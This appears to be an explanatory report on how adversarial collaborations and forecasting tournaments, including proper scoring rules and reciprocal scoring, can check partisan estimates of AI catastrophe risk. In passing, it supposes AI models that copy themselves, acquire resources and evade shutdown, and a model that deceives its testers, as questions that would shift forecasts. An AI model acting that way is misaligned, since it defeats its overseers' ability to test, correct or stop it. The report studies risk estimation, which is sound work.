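# Adversarial collaborations and forecasting tournaments as checks on partisan risk estimates

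## Why a risk estimate from an interested source needs checking

Adversarial collaborations and forecasting tournaments are two methods for getting usable probabilities from people who disagree about the future. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work on a joint project under rules they agree on beforehand. In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to defined events, and the organizers score their accuracy. Both methods come from psychology, and researchers first used them on laboratory disputes and questions about politics and markets. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people forecast, has applied them to the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe this century.

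A person who wants money, votes or legal powers to prevent a disaster usually also estimates its probability, and benefits if the audience believes the estimate. If a fire-safety firm exaggerates, the customer can ask an insurer how often houses burn, but there is no such record for human extinction. Errors also matter more when so many lives are at stake. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01% risk of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths and a 1% risk to 80 million, and most listeners have no feel for the difference between the two percentages.

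### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers know the extreme form of this problem as Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky (2007) named it in *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. Pascal decides by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. At first this protects him. He allows a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would come back with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would come back with 20,000, so a bigger promise does not persuade him.

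Then the mugger claims magical powers to deliver any amount of happy life he promises. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days for it. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 days, which is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over. In general, someone who reasons this way accepts the deal whenever *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the promise is good, *V* is the benefit promised and *c* is the value of what they give up. Once Pascal has settled on a *p*, however small, the mugger can get the wallet by naming a large enough *V*.

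*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) sets the mugging in a pub, without magic. A stranger says that a plague is coming and that one more pint will keep a vaccine factory running. The victim gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the pint story one in a million, so the chance of both is one in a quadrillion. The stranger then cites published estimates that ten quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives, which means the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

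Warnings about AI mostly don't rely on tiny probabilities as a Pascal's mugging does, at least judging by the numbers. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction was within a decade, gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, objects that a high baseline risk is irrelevant. Suppose God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the chance that your wallet makes a difference is tiny. The post argues that an individual's chance of helping to avert an AI catastrophe is high enough to escape this problem. One commenter replied that the calculation should also include the chance of causing a catastrophe by mistake.

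The argument for drastic action on AI risk is not a Pascal's mugging if its probability estimates are sound, but those estimates usually come from the person asking for the action. A 10% estimate can justify drastic action without an astronomical payoff, so it is more worth checking than an estimate of one in a quadrillion.

### Interests on both sides

People who warn of a danger are often accused of profiting from the warning. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means frightening the government into rules that suit the company. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the job (Fortune, 2026). The communication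 scholar Serazio (2026) makes a commercial version of it in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings, and investors may well pay more for a technology that sounds powerful enough to end civilization. Campaigners, safety researchers and their funders have a less obvious stake, because their grants and standing would shrink if everyone came to think the risk negligible.

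Some people also benefit from low risk estimates. Super PACs (political committees that may spend without limit on elections) backed by OpenAI and the venture firm a16z have been spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the 2026 midterms, including money from Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize for helping to invent deep learning, says he isn't worried, but he also runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Professional skeptics have an interest too, because they need to keep their audiences. Marx (2026), who argues in *Big AI Wants You to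 Believe It Could Destroy the World* that doom stories serve the companies, hosts a podcast called *Tech Won't Save Us*.

None of this shows that anyone's estimate is false. Serazio says the danger can be real even if warning about it also works as a sales pitch. A listener also can't correct an estimate for self-interest without knowing the size and direction of the distortion. OpenAI, for example, gains if investors find its product fearsome and also if legislators stay calm, so its interests could push its estimate either way.

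Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists skeptical of AI doom, would rather discard the estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they list reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk and deliberately leave out reasons why they may underestimate it. They argue that high estimates carry the burden of proof because people use them to justify restricting others' freedom. That rule is defensible for legislators but less helpful to someone who wants to know how large the risk is, and a reader replied under the essay that the uncertainty applies in both directions. Even if the estimates were discarded, people would still rely on unstated ones. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that participants in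 hearings and workshops on AI already assume a risk big enough to matter and seldom say what probability they are starting from.

### Three routes from interest to number

In this report, "source bias" means distortion in an estimate that comes from the interests, loyalties or selection of the people who give it. Correcting for one of these three causes may not correct for the others.

Strategic misreporting means stating a probability one does not believe, for gain. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that someone who really could destroy vast unseen populations, and wanted $5, would do better to exaggerate the threat by an order of magnitude or two and ask for $10. A developer could misreport in the other direction by telling a legislature that the risk is zero while privately thinking it is 5%.

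A source with a motivated belief sincerely holds the probability they report, but interest or identity helped to form it. The clearest evidence comes from the courts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same four offender files on two standard risk-assessment instruments. The researchers led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defense. The "prosecution" experts tended to give higher risk scores than the "defense" experts. Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most people in this work try to be objective, and that not every expert in the study leaned toward the paying side. A more recent paper, *The analysis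 of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, suggests that being hired makes well-meaning experts feel part of a team, and that they then give more weight to evidence that suits the team without noticing. The experiment could not test whether the experts believed their own scores, so some of the gap may be deliberate shading to please a client. But the experts were assigned to sides at random, so their earlier leanings cannot explain it.

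Selection can bias a risk estimate when the people on a panel, or in a whole field, already lean one way before anyone asks them anything. In real trials, lawyers can shop for experts whose attitudes suit them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* raises the difficulty that the pattern of scores in actual cases therefore cannot by itself show what made the experts partial. Suppose all ten members of a panel answer honestly. If nine put a risk at 20% and one puts it at 1%, the average is 18.1%. If one puts it at 20% and nine put it at 1%, the average is 2.9%.

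Narayanan and Kapoor think selection affects the whole AI debate. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier for them to believe AI could wreck it. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, and many effective altruists worry about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in AI safety circles, a high personal estimate of the probability of doom has become a way to show commitment, which is closer to motivated belief than to selection.

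The usual defense of people who warn about AI is easier to judge if we keep the routes separate. Alexander's essay collects good evidence against the claim that the warnings are a corporate plot. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. People seldom pay to repeat a lie, or start telling it years before it can earn them anything, so these cases are strong evidence against strategic misreporting.

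Early conviction counts for much less against the other two routes. Someone who has built a career on a danger has reasons other than money to keep believing in it. Selection would also produce early conviction, since the people who feared AI in 2013 were the most likely to found organizations around that fear. The same kind of selection applies to a developer who joined the industry because he found the fear silly.

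### The two remedies

In an adversarial collaboration, two opponents or opposing camps work together in good faith. They agree in advance on methods and on what evidence would count for each side, often with a neutral moderator, and then they run the study or argue the questions through. They produce a joint account of the evidence and a record of how far each side moved and where they still disagree. Agreement is welcome but not required. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term, and FRI brought the method to AI risk in 2023. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, an earlier appeal for something similar, named two ways it could go wrong. The participants might set out only to prove each other wrong, or both cases might rest so heavily on thought experiments that no available evidence could settle them.

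In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on questions with clear answers and deadlines, and revise them as news comes in. After each deadline, the organizers compare the probabilities with what happened. The tournament produces a track record for each participant and, usually, a combined forecast from the group. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this disciplines partisans. Listeners may take a claim that something "might happen" to mean anything from 10% to 90%, and a pundit who turns out to be wrong can always say that the event nearly happened or is still coming. A numerical probability with a deadline leaves less room for such excuses.

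The forecasters whom FRI later compared with AI experts also came from tournaments. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts on world affairs. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical models. But Tetlock had promised them anonymity, and they had nothing to win or lose in public, so the study measured how experts usually perform rather than the best anyone could do.

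The American intelligence agencies paid for that second test. From 2011 to 2015 their research arm, IARPA, ran tournaments in which five university groups competed to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes and bond yields. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules. The tournaments used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited volunteers from around the world, trained them, put many of them in teams, and won in all four years.

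Each year the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters together in elite teams and called them superforecasters. In the second year, five teams of twelve beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy held up two years in a row. Some experts whom the project consulted had predicted that their scores would fall back toward the average as their luck ran out. The organizers chose the 2% cutoff, which doesn't mark a natural boundary between two kinds of people, and Tetlock and colleagues left open how much the flattering label itself had helped.

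Superforecasters are appealing as a source of estimates in a dispute about AI because they earned their standing on questions where favoring a cause would have lowered their scores. But their skill may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a fine record on elections who announces that aliens will land within the year. Nobody would, or should, believe that prediction because of the forecaster's record on elections.

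Both remedies make use of conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Karger gave an example from FRI's 2023 project. The skeptical participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They also gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If that finding came, they said, their estimate of the risk would rise to 1%. An overall probability has to equal the average of its conditional parts, each weighted by how likely its condition is:

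0.1% = (1% × 1%) + (99% × *x*)

Solving for *x* gives about 0.09%, the risk they should estimate if the finding never comes. The finding would multiply their estimate by ten, while its absence would barely change it. Conditional estimates like these let an outsider see in advance what would change a partisan's mind, and by how much. But they still come from the partisan, as does everything else that goes into a collaboration or a tournament at the start, so it is unclear whether either remedy yields a number that no longer depends on who gave it.

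## How opponents design a test together in science

When scientists disagree, one usually publishes a finding, a rival publishes a critique, and each side keeps running the experiments most likely to favor its own view. Kahneman wanted opponents to run a joint study instead, and he wrote a protocol for it. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman revised the protocol after trying it on a dispute of their own, and published the revised version in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They called the method new, but then published an *Erratum* (2001) because Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done much the same in 1988.

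### The protocol

The published list has eight steps. In brief:

1. Propose a joint study instead of writing a critique. If the differences are deep, ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter, who coordinates the work, referees disagreements and collects the data.
2. Agree on a first study that tests the opposing claims. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says beforehand how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these predictions.
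3. If the sides dispute unpublished data, include a replication in the first study.
4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more experiment.
5. Agree in advance to publish one article under everyone's names. Where disagreement remains, each side writes its own discussion, to a length fixed beforehand.
6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
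7. Work quickly, to agreed deadlines.
8. Give the arbiter the deciding vote on where to publish.

No step requires each side to restate the other's view to the other's satisfaction. The joint article partly serves this purpose, since the arbiter can write the introduction to the debate and both opponents sign it. People who dislike a result quickly think of reasons why the study was unfair, and under step 4 they have to turn the complaint into an extra experiment.

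Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig disagreed about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who was outspoken, had worried about discrimination as a student and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people thought Linda more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This breaks a rule of probability, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a type. Hertwig was interested in a version that asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. He suspected that some people took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, which would make a larger number correct. He suggested the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted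 that the error would disappear, while Kahneman accepted the wording but expected the error to remain.

Mellers, as arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups estimated the number of bank tellers and the number who fit the combined description, so nobody could spot the contradiction by comparing the two. In the first experiment, each person also judged an unrelated category, high school teachers. The average estimates were 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for Hertwig's combined wording, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig used his extra experiment to drop the unrelated category, and the averages became 21.4 and 21.8, as he had predicted. Kahneman used his to add five unrelated categories and have people rank everything first, and the gap returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8.

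Neither man gave up his theory, but both made concessions. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error. Kahneman accepted that people avoid the error under some conditions and called the result of Hertwig's experiment "a complete surprise". They still disagreed about whether ambiguity mattered when people were comparing categories. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues reported a later replication in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the Linda error again, but no support for the ambiguity explanation and no error for James, a second character from the 2001 study.

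### Two disputes that narrowed

Kahneman also took part in the method's best-known success, on whether money makes people happier. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), he and Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey. They found that happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain, but that it stopped rising at around $75,000 a year. Eleven years later, Killingsworth reported in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* that average happiness kept rising well past $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day, to say how they felt at that moment.

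Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) describe in *Income and emotional well-being* how they reconciled the findings, with Mellers as facilitator. The two opponents first agreed that Killingsworth's momentary reports were the better measure, and that Kahneman's plateau was reliable enough that it should appear somewhere in those reports. Together they hypothesized that happiness plateaued only among an unhappy minority. To test this, they used Killingsworth's data to calculate how steeply happiness rose with log income at different levels of happiness, below and above $100,000, roughly Kahneman's threshold after inflation.

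At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope fell only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000, which neither opponent had expected.

They could then explain both mistakes. The Gallup survey had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and high earners averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings. Questions that easy can identify miserable people but can't distinguish contented people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the steep rise in happiness with income among the happiest people offset the plateau among the least happy.

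This is about as close to a resolution as the method has come, but the conditions were favorable. The data already existed, the opponents worked through many drafts, and they acknowledge they were lucky that the two studies fit together so closely. Deaton took no part, and the paper includes a note that readers should not assume he endorses it.

Two camps disagreed about minority salience, the tendency to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. They wanted to know whether people overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used large language models to extract and sort the competing claims and draft experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments that independently varied the ethnicity of the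 minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities. Participants did overestimate, and they overestimated more when the group was a minority in both the display and their community. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together after they saw the results. The researchers suggest that an AI tool can make such projects easier to start and can look impartial to both sides. They didn't compare this collaboration with one run without AI, so the models may have had nothing to do with the convergence.

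### Fixing the verdict in advance

Adversarial collaborators now usually pre-register their studies by filing their predictions and analysis plan in a dated record before they see the data. This is a stricter form of the arbiter's notes in Kahneman's protocol.

Some arithmetic shows why the date matters. Suppose an onlooker thinks theories A and B are equally likely. Before the experiment, supporters of A give a certain result an 80% chance, and supporters of B give it 20%. If the result occurs, the odds shift four to one towards A, so the onlooker should now give A an 80% probability. But if supporters of B can claim afterwards that their theory also made the result 80% likely, the ratio becomes one to one and the onlooker is back at 50%. Pre-registration holds them to the 20%. They can still offer a new explanation, but everyone can see that it came after the result. Kahneman called his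 own account of Hertwig's experiment "admittedly post hoc" and suggested new experiments to check it, such as repeating the study while people were mentally busy.

The protection is weaker if the sides leave open what would count as winning. Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals, both sides are equally rigid, or people at the extremes are the rigid ones. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and dropped every one that any of them thought flawed, which left only one: how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

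They tested it in two pre-registered studies with 6,181 Americans in total. Each participant rated the accuracy of a political statement from 0 to 100, read some evidence for it attributed to a source such as a university, and rated it again. The statements came in pairs that favored opposite sides, such as the claims that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. A moderator, who had not led research supporting any of the three views, analyzed the data.

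In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. Across both studies, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less, and people one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less. When the researchers measured conservatism by attitudes to particular issues instead, it was no longer related to how far people moved.

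Everyone on the team accepted these numbers, but they had deliberately not agreed beforehand how large a difference would matter, and they concede that both main camps can claim the result. People who think the right is more rigid can point out that conservatives moved less whenever self-described ideology made a reliable difference, while people who think the sides are alike can point out that the difference is close to zero. Nobody had committed to treating a one-point gap as improbable, so it could not count heavily against anyone.

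### When the losing side disputes the test

The Cogitate consortium, which tested two leading theories of consciousness, fixed its criteria in advance, but the argument continued anyway. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its proponents locate that network mainly toward the back of the cortex. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, set out which results would support, challenge or refute each theory, and proponents of both endorsed the predictions. Under the plan, some negative results would count as less conclusive because the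 methods might be to blame.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how the consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The consortium recorded brain activity by magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, by magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and by electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients. The theories' proponents left data collection and analysis to research teams committed to neither theory.

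Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers found the first burst but not the second. They doubt that weak instruments explain the missing second burst, because the same region had responded strongly when the picture appeared. Integrated information theorists had predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture, and it did. They had also predicted that areas there would stay synchronized throughout, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. Limited data could more plausibly explain this failure, because only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

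The consortium declined to name a winner and published its own assessment alongside separate interpretations by the two camps, as Kahneman's protocol allows. Ferrante and colleagues had also warned that a theorist could keep the mathematical core of a theory and change only the claim about where in the brain it applies. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* makes the related objection that all three tested predictions were peripheral to the theories. Under those conditions, a proponent can accept every result and give up very little of the theory.

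Much of the hostility came from people outside the collaboration. The New York Times (2025) reported that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for *Nature* in 2023 and doubted that the project meaningfully tested the theories. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticized the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". The critics had never agreed to the predictions or the criteria, so the pre-registration didn't bind them. After publication, Lau said he didn't have the impression that the results had affected the theories. Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, thought the best one can hope for from a successful adversarial collaboration is that other people change their minds.

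Seth's standard suits a reader who cares more about getting a usable estimate than about seeing the two sides reconciled. The record shows which predictions failed and who had endorsed them, whatever the proponents say later. Tononi and others have since sought more data. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same theories in mice and in non-human primates, including monkeys.

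### What a decisive test needs

A joint test can narrow a dispute if the two sides make different predictions about an observation that both accept as relevant and that will be available soon.

Timing was easiest in the income case because Killingsworth already had the data. The consciousness project took seven years from planning to publication. Kahneman and his coauthors wanted short deadlines because they thought delays cause conflict. Short deadlines also matter because anyone who has to act before the result arrives will be acting on the partisans' original estimates.

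Opponents must agree on which evidence is relevant before they know whom it will favor. Kahneman conceded that Killingsworth had the better measure of happiness before either of them knew what a joint analysis would show. The rigidity researchers discarded 43 measures to reach one that they all trusted. In the consciousness case, the proponents accepted the observations as relevant to claims about the brain, but this left their central ideas largely untested.

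Opponents who disagree about theory may still make the same predictions. Reviewing the consciousness results in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue that an experiment can challenge theories without distinguishing between them, because several theories often make the same prediction about the same quantity. An experiment can decide between two theories only if they predict different results. The rigidity study suggests that predictions should specify amounts as well as directions. A gap of one point and a gap of 20 points would both satisfy the prediction that "conservatives will update less."

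Opponents may still disagree after a test that meets all these requirements, as Kahneman and Hertwig did, though their disagreement had narrowed.

### Which routes of bias the protocol reaches

Kahneman's protocol is most useful against motivated belief. Partisans have to say what would count against their view before they know whether it will happen. They can't choose the measure alone, and they may not handle the data at all. These rules give partisans fewer chances to let their attachment to a conclusion affect the evidence, though they don't reduce the attachment itself.

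Adversarial collaboration only partly protects against strategic misreporting. Someone who makes a bold prediction they don't believe risks being publicly proved wrong within months or years. But the protocol doesn't reward people for stating their confidence honestly, and a cautious advocate can protect a cause by agreeing only to tests it will pass.

Adversarial collaboration does little to control how camps and participants are selected. The organizers include both camps, unlike a one-sided panel, but they still decide which camps count and who speaks for them. The New York Times mentions a survey that counted 29 theories of consciousness, and Cogitate tested two. The method also depends on people willing to work with an opponent, and they may be less dogmatic than the colleagues they represent.

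The evidence for the method also has a selection problem, because the same few researchers worked on several of the studies. Mellers was the arbiter in the Linda study, the facilitator in the income study and the lead author of the minority salience study. Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who have promoted adversarial collaboration as a reform of science, coauthored both the rigidity study and the minority salience study. Their enthusiasm doesn't make the results wrong. Also, none of these projects randomly assigned some disputes to adversarial collaboration and others to the usual exchange of critiques, so nobody knows how much of the narrowing would have happened anyway.

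### No such experiment for extinction

A dispute about human extinction takes too long to resolve to make a good test, and waiting would not help much. Suppose one camp puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 20% and the other puts it at 1%. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts after an extinction, so only survival could provide usable evidence. The first camp gave survival an 80% chance and the second gave it 99%. An onlooker who began by thinking the camps equally likely to be right should then give the second a probability of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80), or about 55%, a shift of five percentage points after more than seventy years.

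Opponents can look for earlier events that bear on the question, but then the other two conditions become hard to meet. If a model deceives its testers, a worried researcher may see a warning, while a skeptic may see a fault that engineers will fix. The two may also expect much the same from AI over the next few years and disagree only about what comes after. FRI's 2023 project on AI risk therefore had its participants search for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered sooner and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the larger risk.

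## Paying forecasters for accuracy, and what payment cannot reach

Adversarial collaborations don't pay anyone to state their confidence honestly. Forecasting tournaments do, by rewarding accurate forecasters with money, public credit or both.

Paying forecasters for accuracy works only if they do best by reporting what they believe, and the most obvious scoring formula doesn't ensure this. Suppose organizers charge each forecaster the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 30% and reports 30% expects a charge of (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.3), or 0.42. Reporting 0% lowers the expected charge to 0.30, because they pay 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Forecasters minimize their expected charge by reporting every belief below 50% as zero.

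### Scores that make honesty pay

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, which the IARPA tournaments used, is proper because it squares the gap. If *q* is the reported probability and *x* is the outcome, the score is

(*q* − *x*)²

A forecaster who privately gives the event a probability *p* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

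The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the reported probability *q* equals the forecaster's belief *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 30% and 0.30 by reporting zero.

The logarithmic score is also proper. A forecaster loses −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

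−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The two rules differ most near zero. Reporting 0% for an event that then happens costs 1 under the Brier score and an infinite amount under the log score, so organizers who pay by the log score have to cap the loss somewhere.

Both results assume that payment is proportional to the score. Many contests pay only the winners, which can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. If everyone in a contest thinks an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who reports 0% will outscore those who report 1% 99 times in 100. The other time, they lose the contest and are paid nothing, but they would also have been paid nothing for coming second.

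### When exaggeration pays too

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for someone whose only reward comes from the score. Partisans have other rewards. Suppose a forecaster gains *b* dollars from outside the tournament per unit of reported probability, and the organizers deduct *k* dollars times the Brier score from the fee. Leaving out the fee itself, the forecaster expects

*bq* − *k*[(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)]

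This is highest where *b* − 2*k*(*q* − *p*) = 0, so the most profitable report is

*q* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*)

If a campaigner believes a risk is 5%, with *k* at $1,000 and *b* at $200, or $2 for each percentage point reported, the best report is 5% + 200/2,000, or 15%. The extra ten points bring in $20 from outside and reduce the expected payment for accuracy by $10. A developer with the same belief who loses $2 for each point would prefer to report ten points below it, but can go no lower than 0% and so reports that.

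The size of the distortion, *b*/(2*k*), doesn't depend on what the forecaster believes. A ten-point exaggeration turns 60% into 70%, which might not change anyone's plans, but it turns 1% into 11%. Estimates of small risks therefore need much larger accuracy payments. To keep the same campaigner's report within a tenth of a percentage point of their belief, the organizers would have to raise *k* to $100,000. If a pressure group expected $10,000 in donations for every point, *k* would have to be $50 million to keep its report within one point. Scoring removes strategic misreporting only when the reward for accuracy is much larger than the outside incentive, and forecasting researchers often offer prizes of about $100.

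Reducing *b* may be cheaper. If the organizers publish only the median of a large group's forecasts, one member's exaggeration hardly moves it. Anonymous forecasters also gain no standing from exaggerating, although anonymity takes away the public credit for being right.

### Small probabilities are cheap to shade

Someone who believes a risk is 1% but reports 0.1% understates it tenfold. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, which is about eight cents even when *k* is $1,000. Under the log score, the expected penalty is about 0.014.

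The two scores use different scales, so it helps to compare each penalty with the penalty for a more familiar error. Someone who believes 50% and reports 40% loses 0.01 under the Brier score and about 0.02 under the log score. The penalty for the tenfold understatement is less than a hundredth of that under the Brier score, but roughly 70% of it under the log score. The log score is therefore the better choice when the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

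An outside interest also distorts forecasts less under the log score. The best report then satisfies *q* − *p* = (*b*/*k*)*q*(1 − *q*), so the distortion shrinks as the probability approaches zero. Setting *k* at $500 makes the log payment about as strict as the $1,000 Brier payment for beliefs near 50%. The campaigner who believed 5% would then report about 7.9%, compared with 15% under the Brier payment.

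Neither rule solves the problem that the events are rare. When an event with a 1% chance does not happen, a forecaster who reported 0.1% scores better than one who honestly reported 1%. Organizers would need about a hundred such questions before they could expect even one of the events to happen and show the difference. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the published figures for extinction may be too high or too low.

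### Why nobody can pay out on extinction

A payment due in 2100 means little to most people forecasting today. Forecasters can also ignore any penalty they would owe if humanity went extinct, because nobody would be left to collect it. The Brier and log scores reward honest forecasts of elections, but without that penalty they reward a forecast of zero for extinction, whatever the forecaster believes. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* is zero.

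Earlier events are hard to use as substitutes for the outcome being forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes existential risk as a domain with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". It proposes scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict one another's forecasts.

### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a payment could work. The organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into two teams that have no contact. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the prediction's distance from that median. The organizers can pay as soon as the forecasts are in. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the other team to try hard to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the stable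 Schelling point. A Schelling point is an answer that people settle on without communicating, because each expects the others to choose it.

Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize if all three answers match, whichever number they pick. The lazy answers stop being stable if Anna always does the modeling, Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, and everyone expects serious modelers to reach the same figure. That last assumption is fairly safe for next month's oil price but much less so for AI risk, where people who have studied the question for years still disagree by orders of magnitude.

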